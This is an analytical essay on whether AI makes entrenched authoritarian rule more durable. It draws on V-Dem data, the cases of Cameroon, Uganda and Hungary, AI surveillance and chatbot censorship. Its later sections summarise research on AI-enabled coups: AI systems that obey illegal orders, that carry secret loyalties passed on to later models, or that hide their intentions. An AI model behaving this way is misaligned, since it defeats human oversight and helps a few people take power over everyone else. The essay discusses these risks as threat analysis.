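# Entrenched leaders and AI: does the technology make authoritarian rule more or less likely?

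## How rulers keep power and how they lose it

An entrenched leader is a long-serving ruler who has weakened the institutions or rivals that could remove them. Teodoro Obiang has led Equatorial Guinea for 47 years and Paul Biya has led Cameroon since 1982, according to Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe vote to extend president's term underscores the staying power*. Rulers like these have kept power for decades through courts, patronage (jobs and money in exchange for support), managed elections and security forces. Governments can now also use artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers disagree about how much difference it makes. Some think entrenched leaders do not need it. Others expect it to make their rule harder to end, lead them into serious errors, or help the citizens who want them gone. All of these views draw on older findings about how autocrats keep and lose power.

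### Autocracies, hybrid regimes and entrenched leaders

In an autocracy, voters cannot remove their leaders through free and fair elections. A hybrid regime holds real elections but tilts them heavily towards the incumbent, for instance by harassing critics or interfering with the courts. Opposition parties can run in these elections and occasionally win.

The most widely used count comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the world's governments at the end of 2025 into four types.

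| Type | What defines it | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 2.3 billion |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that are not free and fair | 57 | 3.8 billion |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | 56 | 1.6 billion |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive | 31 | 0.6 billion |

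There are 92 autocracies, with 74% of the world's population, and 87 democracies. Thirteen of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could have put them in the wrong group, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

V-Dem has no category called "hybrid regime". Its closest is electoral autocracy, which includes Russia and Equatorial Guinea as well as Hungary, where the opposition went on to win in 2026. The Human Rights Foundation's *A Democracy Index Built to Inform Action* (2026) does use the term, and counts 3.1 billion people under hybrid authoritarian regimes and three billion under fully authoritarian ones. The foundation is an advocacy group and uses its own checklist of 45 indicators, yet its total for all autocracies, 75% of humanity, almost matches V-Dem's.

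Autocratisation is a country's movement away from democracy, whatever its starting point, and democratisation is the reverse. V-Dem lists a country as autocratising when small yearly falls in its democracy score add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that test, 44 countries with 41% of the world's people were autocratising in 2025, and 18 countries with 5% were democratising. Because the list tracks change, it includes the United States, which V-Dem still classifies as a democracy. It leaves out Russia because, as Nord and colleagues point out, the country's decline ended in a stable autocracy.

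Leaders entrench themselves by weakening the means of removing them, and their age is a poor guide to whether they have done so. Malawi's president, Peter Mutharika, is 85, but he returned to office in 2025 through a competitive election. In Togo, by contrast, Faure Gnassingbé switched the country from a presidential to a parliamentary system, which lets him govern indefinitely under a new title. Djibouti's Ismail Omar Guelleh removed the age limit that barred him from a sixth term. Zimbabwe's National Assembly voted in June 2026 to postpone the 2028 election to 2030 and to have lawmakers choose future presidents. Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) describes such evasion of term limits as increasingly common worldwide.

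Many of these leaders first won power in ordinary elections. In testimony published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019), the political scientist Andrea Kendall-Taylor noted that coups caused 64% of democratic collapses between 1946 and 1999. In the decade before her testimony, power grabs by elected leaders caused 40% of collapses, about as many as coups did.

### Threats from insiders and from the public

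Svolik (2012) argues that every authoritarian ruler must manage two conflicts. One is with the masses, who can protest or, where elections are meaningful, vote the ruler out. The other is with the elites who share power: generals, ministers and party officials who can stage a coup or refuse orders when the ruler needs them.

Rulers face threats from the public and from insiders, and handling one affects the other. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, found that Mexico's presidents repressed an opposition they had long tolerated, partly to reassure their own party elite, which feared that economic reform would dilute its influence.

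For most of the last century, insiders were a bigger danger to rulers than popular revolts were. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* counts how individual leaders left office. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10% of those who lost it in the decade to 2012. The share removed by revolts rose from 4% during the Cold War to 12% after it. The remaining leaders left through elections, term limits, civil war or death.

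The pattern is similar for whole regimes and for individual leaders. Coups brought down about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests brought down 16%, according to *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9% of regime falls and protests for 23%. Elections ended about as many regimes as protests did, and many of those elections took place amid mass protest.

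These figures are shares of all exits, so fewer coups would raise the share of other exits even if those exits were no more common. If nothing but the number of coups had changed, the share of regimes falling to protest would have risen from 16% to about 22%. The regime figures are therefore better evidence that coups declined than that protest became more dangerous to regimes. The same calculation raises the share of leaders removed by revolt from 4% to only about 7%, well short of the actual 12%, which suggests that revolts did become somewhat more of a threat to leaders.

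Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer several reasons for the change. Military governments, where coups are the normal way to replace a leader, made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10% afterwards. Western governments began to suspend aid after coups. Social media made it easier for large crowds to organise, although it also lets rulers track them.

Coups have since come back in one region, Africa. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven there between 2020 and 2025. Madagascar shows how hard it is to separate coups from popular uprisings in practice. Weeks of youth-led protest there ended in 2025 when soldiers took power. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, they were from the same elite unit that had helped install the president, Andry Rajoelina, in 2009. Protesters usually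 win when part of the army stops obeying the ruler, since they can seldom overpower it themselves.

The fall of a leader often does not end the regime, meaning the group that rules and the rules by which it picks leaders and makes policy. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same circle and little changed. The Shah of Iran's fall in 1979 did end the regime, but another autocracy replaced it. Tunisia moved towards democracy after Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, traced 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Venezuela is a recent example of the more common outcome, in which the regime survives. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez,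 took over.

Whether democracy follows a leader's exit seems to depend partly on how the leader loses power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45% of exits by revolt and 10% of successful coups, compared with 20% of all exits between 1950 and 2012. The revolts themselves may not account for the whole difference, since countries where citizens can organise on that scale may already be closer to democracy.

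Elections can remove an entrenched leader too. Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power in Hungary ended in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election (Visegrad Insight, *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory*, 2026). Tisza took 55.3% of the vote and Orbán's Fidesz 36.7%, on a turnout of 79%, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary by pro-democracy campaigners. Personalist dictators, who have neither a strong party nor a united military to constrain them, have more to fear from losing power. According to *How Tyrants Fall*, two-thirds of them end up in prison, in exile or dead afterward, which gives them good reason to spend heavily on staying in power.

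### Three problems of ruling by fear

The *dictator's dilemma*, named by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, is that repression makes people hide their views, so a ruler who represses knows less about threats. Similarly, a restaurant owner who fires waiters for passing on complaints will stop hearing them, and will think the food is excellent until customers stop coming. A ruler's information can be distorted when citizens keep quiet, and also when advisers soften bad news before passing it on. *The Dictator Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2023) models the second kind of distortion mathematically.

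*Preference falsification*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly expressing support that one does not privately feel. It hides citizens' real views from one another as well as from the ruler. Suppose ten employees applaud a plan that each privately thinks is bad. The boldest would object if one colleague objected first, and the other nine would need one, two, three and so on up to nine objectors before them. Nobody starts, so the applause continues. Then the boldest has a bad morning and objects alone. The colleague who needed one objector joins in, then the colleague who needed two, and soon all ten are objecting, though their private opinions have barely changed. This is why a dictatorship can look solid for years and collapse in weeks, and why hardly anyone, including the people in the crowd, sees it coming.

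Rulers choosing subordinates face a *loyalty-competence trade-off*, because able subordinates are more useful but also better placed to overthrow them. In a formal model by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, capable advisers are better at judging whether a plot will succeed, and so know when betrayal is likely to benefit them. Weak rulers have the most reason to fear betrayal, so they are the most inclined to choose mediocre advisers. They then govern with worse advice, which aggravates the dictator's dilemma.

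AI might help a ruler stay in power by gathering information that frightened people withhold, keeping would-be protesters from finding each other, or doing work that the ruler would otherwise have to entrust to a clever general. It may not do any of these well.

### The tools, and what to ask about them

*Face recognition* matches camera images to a database of known people. In an interview with J.J. Gould, the political scientist Steven Feldstein discussed a Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases. The review found that the police had used the technology in the arrests of hundreds of people. At first the police detained people who had already joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine, they began stopping people on their way to demonstrations.

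*Automated censorship* filters text and images faster than human censors can read them. *Risk scoring* combines records about a person or message into a number that is supposed to measure how dangerous that person or message is. Feldstein describes such a system in China's Xinjiang region, where data from face recognition and biometric scans guide tens of thousands of security officers.

*Generated propaganda* covers machine-written posts and deepfakes (forged audio or video of real people). *Chatbots* answer questions in conversation, so they can shape what citizens learn about their government. *Software agents* carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching files and writing up a case, with little supervision. Today's chatbots and agents are newer than most of the evidence on autocracy. The regime figures from Frantz and colleagues, for example, stop in 2017.

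Feldstein links the demand for these tools to the change in how autocrats fall. A ruler who fears the public has to watch millions of people, rather than the few hundred who might stage a coup. This used to require an enormous staff. The East German secret police, for example, had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens.

Arguments about AI and entrenched rule often mix up three questions that call for different evidence.

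Rulers can entrench themselves without AI. Biya had been in office for decades before AI tools were in wide use. The trend toward longer-lasting dictatorships also predates most of these tools. The typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, according to an analysis by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright that Democracy Digest quotes.

Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary counts against the idea that AI is sufficient to keep a ruler in power. His party campaigned with AI-generated material in 2026 and lost badly. However, propaganda is only one use of AI, and Hungary was never a police state.

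A single case cannot show whether AI changes an autocrat's odds of keeping power, because the effect could be large and still be invisible in any one country. If a hundred autocrats each run a 5% risk of losing office every year, about 36 of them will still be in power after twenty years. If the yearly risk is 4%, about 44 will be. Those eight extra rulers would matter a great deal to the people living under them, but nobody could tell which eight stayed in power because of the technology. To detect such an effect, researchers have to compare many governments over many years and allow for the fact that rulers who expect trouble are probably the most eager to buy surveillance tools. Otherwise the tools could look useless, or even harmful to the ruler, when they were in fact preventing something worse.

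## The view that entrenched leaders do not need AI

One view is that AI adds very little for leaders who are already entrenched. Control of the courts, elections, patronage and security forces is an old, fairly cheap and proven way to stay in office, so a leader who already has it should face few dangers that AI could reduce.

Hardly anyone argues this in full. The closest published statement is *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), who doubt that AI gives consolidated autocracies a decisive advantage. They point out that even in China, the Communist Party's control still rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. But they think AI is of some use to Beijing, since digital surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise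 anonymously. They expect AI to help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. In *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) adds that a ruler who can see every dissident still depends on people to act against them, and those people can shirk or disobey. The rest of the case comes from research on how autocrats survive, most of which does not discuss AI.

### Term limits and the courts

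Term limits are a useful test of the older methods because a president who outstays one is easy to spot. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied 106 countries that had such limits after 2000. Up to August 2018, they found 234 occasions when a president's permitted time was due to run out and 60 attempts to get round the limit, 40 of which succeeded.

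| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder president and keep control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Even China's government, which routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech, had the legislature amend it in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay in office. A government can deny censorship more easily than it can hide how long a president has been in power. Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994, removed his own term limit by amendment in 2004. The rarest method, delaying an election, had worked all three times presidents tried it before the recent vote to postpone Zimbabwe's 2028 election.

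Courts seldom stop presidents from staying in office. Versteeg and colleagues found only one that ever had, Colombia's, and courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts. Popular resistance caused most of the failures, and in Paraguay and Burkina Faso protesters set fire to the parliament building. Constitutional amendments accounted for 15 of the 20 failures, partly because they were the most common method and partly because an amendment gives opponents a public event to organise against.

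These figures support only part of the argument. Most of the attempts came before governments had today's AI, and two-thirds succeeded, so the old methods often work. But a third failed, and the real risk of failure is probably higher, because presidents who expected to fail would not have tried. Mass protest usually defeated the failed attempts, and preventing protest is one of the main reasons rulers want AI surveillance, so even a leader who controls every court may still have a use for it.

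### Patronage and repression

Rulers also stay in office by rewarding the people who keep them there. The economist Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled this in countries with sharp ethnic divisions, such as Kenya under Daniel arap Moi. *Dictatorships Often Survive with Local Support*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, explains that the leader gives his own ethnic group jobs, roads and access to schools. Even members of the group who dislike him may have reason to keep him, because the next leader could come from a rival group and favour that one instead.

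Suppose, using invented figures, that the group gets benefits worth 40 a year from its leader. A better leader from the same group would provide 60, and a leader from a rival group would provide nothing. If these two outcomes were equally likely after the present leader's removal, the group could expect 30 on average, so it does better to keep him. He could even cut the benefits to 31 without giving his supporters a reason to rebel. Because they fear the alternative, he can keep their loyalty while giving them less, and he does not have to know what any particular supporter is thinking.

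A model can show that an explanation is consistent, but not that it is true of Kenya or any other country. This one also suggests that patronage is cheap only for the leader. He raises taxes on everyone, including his own supporters, to pay for it, and the economy suffers because he allocates money by political favouritism. That makes patronage vulnerable when money runs short.

Repression also helps keep insiders loyal, as it did in Mexico. Kaire says about half of all autocracies became more abusive after opening up their economies, because privatisation and foreign trade can enrich people outside the regime. Only rulers who depend on powerful insiders have to reassure them this way. Kaire thinks Cuba's leader may be such a ruler, because the party and army have gained power relative to the leader since the late 2010s.

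If Kaire is right, AI could be a poor substitute for this kind of repression. A surveillance system that quietly prevented protests would protect the ruler from the public, but it might reassure nervous generals less than visible arrests would.

### Paul Biya in Cameroon

Biya used nearly all of these methods to win his eighth term in October 2025, at 92. Parliament had abolished presidential term limits in 2008. In July 2025 the electoral commission barred Maurice Kamto, who had come second in 2018, on the grounds that a rival faction of his party had put forward another candidate. According to BBC News' *Can the world's oldest president keep his title* (2025), the Constitutional Council confirmed the ban. Biya appoints the members of both bodies.

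After the vote, the council dismissed every complaint and declared Biya the winner with 53.66%, as Chatham House's *Suppression of post-election protests in Cameroon* (2025) recounts. Issa Tchiroma Bakary, a former minister who officially came second, said he had won with 54.8%. When his supporters protested, police and gendarmes fired live ammunition. Human Rights Watch's *Cameroon* (2025) cites estimates of 48 people killed, from United Nations sources, and 55, from the opposition. Lawyers for the detainees said security forces had locked up as many as 2,000 people.

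AI played a documented but minor part. BBC Pidgin's *Paul Biya use AI-generated video to market imsef* (2025) reports that Biya's official X account posted an AI-generated campaign video on 27 September, while he was on a private trip to Europe. Voters objected that his opponents were out meeting people, and after the backlash he came home and held his only rally of the campaign. OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election* (2025) describes parties, including the opposition Social Democratic Front, using AI to fake pictures of large crowds. Eyong's *Will 92-year-old Biya win Cameroon's presidency again?* (2025) reports that young people at rallies for Biya's party said they had received money to attend, an older way of producing a crowd.

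It can be hard to tell whether technology played a part in an arrest. According to the lawyer of one arrested man, a 63-year-old engineer, gendarmes beat him and questioned him about a voice message in a family WhatsApp group in which he had urged relatives to vote for Tchiroma. The authorities might have found the message with software, or a relative might have reported it, but the lawyer's account to Human Rights Watch doesn't settle which.

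Biya's hold on the army dates from 1984, when soldiers of the presidential guard tried to overthrow him. *Cameroon’s President Went Abroad for Months* (Warner, 2026) describes how he then removed officers he did not trust and filled the military leadership with loyal ones, about two-thirds of them from his own Beti ethnic group. He also divided power among the regular army, the gendarmes and the presidential guard so that they could check one another, and an elite battalion reports directly to the presidency. A general who wanted to seize power would have to win over the other forces or defeat them. In the summer of 2026 Biya spent 73 days abroad, based at a Geneva hotel, and was still president when he came back.

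### Yoweri Museveni in Uganda

Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986 and won his seventh elected term on 15 January 2026. The official result gave him 71.6% of the vote and his main challenger, the singer Bobi Wine, 24.72%, according to The Standard's *It's Museveni's seventh heaven, democracy's hell* (2026). Another rival, Kizza Besigye, was on trial for treason. The Standard's *Uganda votes under internet blackout and police crackdown* reports that he was abducted in Kenya in 2024 and brought before a Ugandan military court. In the weeks before the vote, the authorities arrested the human rights activist Sarah Bireete and ordered at least ten non-governmental organisations to stop work, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

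Two days before the vote, the government cut off the internet by having the communications regulator send an order to the telephone companies. Officials said they wanted to prevent misinformation and incitement to violence. Critics told Semafor that the real purpose was to weaken protests if people disputed the result. Cameroon also had internet trouble around its election, including a major outage four days before the council announced the result.

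The most advanced technology in Uganda's election, the machines that check voters' identities by their biometric data, seems to have broken down. *Uganda's 2026 Presidential Election* (Chahali, 2026), a post on an intelligence blog, describes widespread failures that forced polling stations to go back to manual checks. Museveni still won by 47 points. These accounts of the election do not mention AI, but that is only weak evidence that the security forces did not use it, since police rarely explain how they found the people they arrest.

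An internet shutdown is easy to impose, but it stops ordinary business along with protest planning, and it keeps the police from reading what their opponents would have posted. The Institute for Security Studies' *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?* argues that the Ugandan shutdown may have deepened public mistrust. Human rights lawyers are suing the regulator and the telephone companies over it.

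### Viktor Orbán's defeat

Orbán had modern tools and sixteen years in power, but he lost Hungary's election in April 2026 and had to give up power. Like Orbán, Biya campaigned with AI-generated material and faced voters who were tired of him. Biya's official share of the vote fell from 71% in 2018 to less than 54%, but he stayed in power. He had kept his best-known opponent off the ballot, his appointees announced the result, and his security forces shot at people who disputed it. The countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only one piece of evidence, but it fits the idea that control of the vote count and the security forces matters far more than AI propaganda.

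Orbán's defeat also suggests that the old methods are not always enough. He had years to tilt the rules in his favour and still lost. In bpb's *Autoritarismus* (2026), a German essay collection, the political scientist Felix Wiebrecht notes that many countries that have moved away from democracy later reverse course. The view that leaders do not need AI therefore fits Cameroon better than it fits a hybrid regime, where the opposition can still win.

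Using Biya and Museveni as evidence also introduces survivorship bias. They are famous because they stayed in power. A study of only rulers with forty years in office will make the traditional methods look very effective, because it leaves out the rulers for whom those methods failed.

### Needing AI and gaining from it

The two African elections show that a ruler could win another term in 2025 or 2026 with little visible help from AI, but they do not rule out that AI would have been useful. A ruler who has held power for decades without it might still be more secure with it.

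AI might have made Biya's victory less bloody and less risky. The army moved soldiers to the cities from the Far North, where they had been facing Islamist militants, and the European Union criticised the crackdown. If the police could have identified the protest organisers in advance, he might have needed fewer troops. AI seems less likely to have helped with his underlying problem, which was that many voters wanted him gone and could see that others did too.

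AI might have let Museveni censor more precisely. Automated censorship could in principle block calls to protest while leaving banks and shops online. Even a president who was going to win anyway would benefit, because he would avoid some of the economic damage and resentment that an internet shutdown causes.

Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network that Bencherif cites in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*. The official reason for buying the cameras is to reduce crime, but the researchers found little evidence that they do, and found them concentrated in areas where opposition parties organise. Bencherif concludes that AI is making authoritarian control cheaper and more powerful. The spending shows that rulers want these systems, and the cameras'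 locations suggest why, but neither proves that the systems keep anyone in office. Chinese firms and banks supply or finance much of the equipment, so governments may be buying some of it because the loans are easy to get.

AI could also make little difference in most years but a great deal in a bad one, such as when insiders split from the leader. Biya faced such a split in 2025, when Tchiroma and another northern ally, Bello Bouba Maigari, left the government to run against him. Surveillance might have warned him earlier, though he would still have had to decide whether to pay them, jail them or let them go. Kaire suggests that AI could also make a leader less dependent on the established elite. In China, Xi has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state favours AI firms that share his priorities, so the people who grow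 rich in those firms may owe their success to him personally. Kaire cautions that nobody yet knows how far this will go. It is hardly an option for Cameroon, which has no comparable AI industry.

An economic crisis would be a more direct test, because it leaves less money for patronage. Africa Intelligence's *Biya set to trigger parliamentary vote* (2026) reports that Cameroon's government had long considered postponing its parliamentary elections again because it was short of cash and the ruling party feared losing its majority. After two earlier postponements, Biya has now called them for 7 February 2027, according to *Cameroon Sets February 7, 2027, for Long-Delayed Legislative and Municipal Elections* (2026). A ruler who can no longer pay all his supporters may try to monitor them instead, but whether this works depends partly on the police and soldiers, who also expect to be paid.

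Succession is probably the greatest weakness. Reuters' *Cameroon approves role of vice president to 93-year-old Biya* (2026) reports that Cameroon's parliament voted 200 to 18 in April 2026 to create a vice president who would automatically take over if Biya died or became incapacitated. Biya had not appointed one by September, perhaps because a designated successor would give ambitious insiders someone else to rally around. If he dies with the post empty, the Constitutional Council must declare a vacancy and the president of the Senate must call an election. Warner warns that the security forces could then unite behind a deal, block one another or split between rival candidates. The arrangement that has protected Biya from a coup could therefore make his death more dangerous for the regime.

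Uganda faces a similar problem. Museveni was 81 when he won his seventh term. In *Uganda election* (2026), Chatham House expected the question of who will succeed him to dominate that term, along with pressure from young people for a better economy.

AI might help whoever controls the presidency's files and surveillance systems to discover a plot in time. But in a disputed succession, rivals would be fighting over that control. In Cameroon, one contender, Ferdinand Ngoh Ngoh, already signs documents on the president's behalf and would presumably have a head start. He would still need officers to obey him, and knowing what they say in private would not make them obey. He might need them less if AI became capable enough to replace them. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that systems more capable than top human experts could be made loyal to a single leader, who would then depend much less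 on soldiers and officials.

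## The view that AI makes authoritarian rule stronger and harder to end

Every dictator depends on other people to read intercepted letters, guard the palace and fire on crowds, and any of these people may be lazy, corrupt or unwilling. Researchers who expect AI to strengthen autocracy think that this dependence has always limited how repressive a government can be, and that AI could remove it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The political scientist Rory Truex quotes the main passage in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Amodei writes that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are ...". An autocracy that used AI instead would not face those limits, and he fears that citizens would find such a regime extremely difficult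 to reform or overthrow.

The argument is much more speculative about machine soldiers, which no government has yet fielded, than about surveillance tools, which governments already own.

### What a secret police could not read

Even the East German secret police could follow only a fraction of what people said to each other. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million adults each spend half an hour a day on the phone. With two people on each call, that makes 2.5 million hours of conversation a day. Listening to all of it in eight-hour shifts would take about 312,000 people, or one adult in 32, and they would have no time to compare calls. If software could transcribe and sort an hour of talk for ten cents, it could process every call for $250,000 a day, or 80 cents a day for each listener it replaced.

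Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, recalls that in George Orwell's *1984*, state employees watch people through two-way screens in their homes. Orwell's characters never know whether anyone is watching them at a given moment, whereas AI could monitor people all the time.

Language models can also detect meanings that older software would miss. Police have long been able to search messages for particular words, but a search for "protest" will not find a message suggesting that everyone take a walk past the ministry at noon on Sunday. A language model can work out what that message probably means and check whether forty other people received something similar. When someone becomes a suspect, it can also read through years of stored messages, which few police forces ever had the staff to do.

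Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California San Diego, told Truex that AI might also ease the principal-agent problem, in which the people who do a job have different interests from the person who wants it done. An informer may protect a cousin or invent a plot to please his superiors. Software does not have such motives, although the people who set it up may.

Jennifer Pan, a Stanford researcher whom Truex interviewed alongside Roberts, is not sure that surveillance will become easier overall. The models that help governments read text also help everyone produce more of it. The added volume may not be much of an obstacle, since a tenfold increase would cost only about $8 a day for each listener in the example above. Separating real conversations from machine-written ones could be harder.

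*AI-tocracy*, a study of police purchases in China, found that face recognition reduced protest there. But cheaper surveillance does not automatically reduce unrest, because police still have to act on what they learn.

### Censorship and persuasion

Governments have also needed people to censor and to write propaganda. China's "50-cent army" consists of people, often government officials, who post on social media to distract the public from sensitive subjects. Roberts calls this tactic flooding, and thinks much of the posting is already no longer done by hand.

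Chatbots may be easier to censor than social media. Roberts compares chatbots to television before cable, when most people got their information from a handful of channels. To control social media, a government has to deal with millions of users, but it can control chatbots through a few companies. China blocks ChatGPT, so most people there use domestic models such as DeepSeek, which the government requires to censor. Pan, who has compared Chinese and Western models, says the Chinese ones clearly stopped answering questions about forbidden people and events after this requirement took effect.

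The censorship can be clumsy. Pan once asked DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall, and it deleted the conversation when Mao Zedong came up. Users would find it much harder to notice an answer that left something out than an obvious deletion like this.

Roberts told Truex that there is a lot of evidence that AI is very persuasive, perhaps more so than human writers, though she wonders whether people will learn to discount it as they get used to it. Pan is less worried. She accepts that models have swayed voters in some experiments but doubts they would do so in real elections, where many campaigns compete for voters' limited attention. Her argument applies less to countries where the government can silence competing campaigns. Pan does worry about what could happen if people came to rely on a few models controlled by one actor.

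A ruler who controlled a popular chatbot might prefer to influence people without their noticing. A small effect would rarely save an unpopular leader. If slanted answers had moved one in a hundred Hungarian voters from Tisza to Fidesz, Orbán's party would still have lost, by 16.6 points instead of 18.6. But a state could slant its chatbot's answers on hundreds of subjects for years, and the effects might accumulate or fade.

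Truex suggests that a government could send each citizen the message most likely to keep them away from a protest. Roberts replies that research on targeted messages has not found large effects so far, though targeting could still matter if it worked on a few important people.

Propaganda can also help a ruler without making him more popular. People who oppose a government often don't know how many others agree with them, because many hide their real views in public (preference falsification). Thousands of machine-written posts praising the leader could make his opponents feel alone even if the posts convinced none of them. An experiment that measures only changes in people's own opinions would miss that effect.

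### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Even with surveillance and propaganda, a ruler depends on the people who enforce his orders. Madagascar's president lost power in 2025 when soldiers turned against him. The fullest account of how AI might change this dependence is an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and describe three ways advanced AI could weaken it.

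One is *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly obey a single leader. Suppose an army facing a foreign threat hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers also train them to follow the law, but nobody settles what they should do when an order is illegal. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues do not think AI systems would be this obedient by default, because there would be pressure to make them respect the law. But leaders would push for obedience, and it is hard to write rules that make a robot refuse to join a coup without also making it refuse legitimate orders.

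AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create them. That person could tell the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. An army could eventually buy systems that were secretly loyal to the head of the company. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, although in early 2025 the deception was still basic and easy to discover.

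The remaining danger is *exclusive access*, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. They might use it to design weapons, hack an army's robots or find weaknesses in a constitution. If their opponents had equally good AI, each side could keep the other in check.

Forethought's report is mainly about people seizing power, but an entrenched leader already has it. Singular loyalty would probably be the most useful of the three to him, because it would protect him from his own generals. He would not have to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, and a ruler might be able to defeat a coup with a few battalions of loyal machines.

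Secret loyalties would be more of a threat to the ruler. A president who bought robot guards from abroad could not be sure whose orders they would follow in a crisis. Officials in Russia and the United Arab Emirates already talk of handing half of government work to AI. But in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) argues that the engineers who maintain such systems would gain power over the ruler.

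If AI systems reliably obeyed a ruler, he would be less likely to lose power in many of the usual ways. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI. He would then have fewer potential plotters to fear and fewer supporters to pay. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. Davidson and colleagues also think AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals long after his death. Such a regime might never face the kind of succession crisis that threatens Cameroon.

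All this depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power and that can also do physical work. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They calculated that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or even billions of AI workers, if each needed no more computing power than a human brain. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would also have to improve a great deal to match humans at every task.

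If AI does become this capable, governments may have little time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Laws and institutions would not adapt that quickly.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies check their systems for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that nobody controls all of it. They wrote these proposals for democracies. A leader who appoints the judges and the generals is unlikely to impose such limits on himself, so he may face only the limits his suppliers have built in.

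### Workers, soldiers and the vote

AI could also weaken the public by making rulers less dependent on ordinary workers and soldiers. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) asks why elites agreed to share power when democracies first emerged. Based on a review of earlier research, he concludes that they did so partly because they needed things that only the public could provide.

Governments found it easier to raise large armies when they offered political rights in return, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Citizens who faced higher taxes to fund wars also asked for the vote in exchange. Industrial employers needed educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power.

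If drones do the fighting and AI does the skilled work, elites will get much less in return for sharing power. They may also have more to lose. Von Knebel expects automation to widen the gap between rich and poor, and a poorer majority would probably vote for more redistribution. He warns that much of the public could become irrelevant, which he considers harder to fight than exploitation. Exploited workers can at least stop working, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978, when their strike brought the country's oil exports close to a halt and helped to bring down the Shah. The Shah could have ignored those workers if machines had run the oil fields.

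Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but one that nobody has to plan. They argue that states and economies have served human interests largely because they could not function without human participation. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, they expect competition to push organisations to use fewer people, and those that resist to lose out. In their account, humanity as a whole could permanently lose its influence, so a dictator who welcomed the process might end up as powerless as his subjects.

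The historical evidence for the bargaining argument is less clear than its logic. A government can depend on its people and still deny them a free vote. The Soviet Union needed millions of soldiers and engineers, and most of today's 92 autocracies could not survive without human workers and troops. Other countries extended the vote without such an obvious need. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893, when it was not fighting a major war, and India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its adults could not read.

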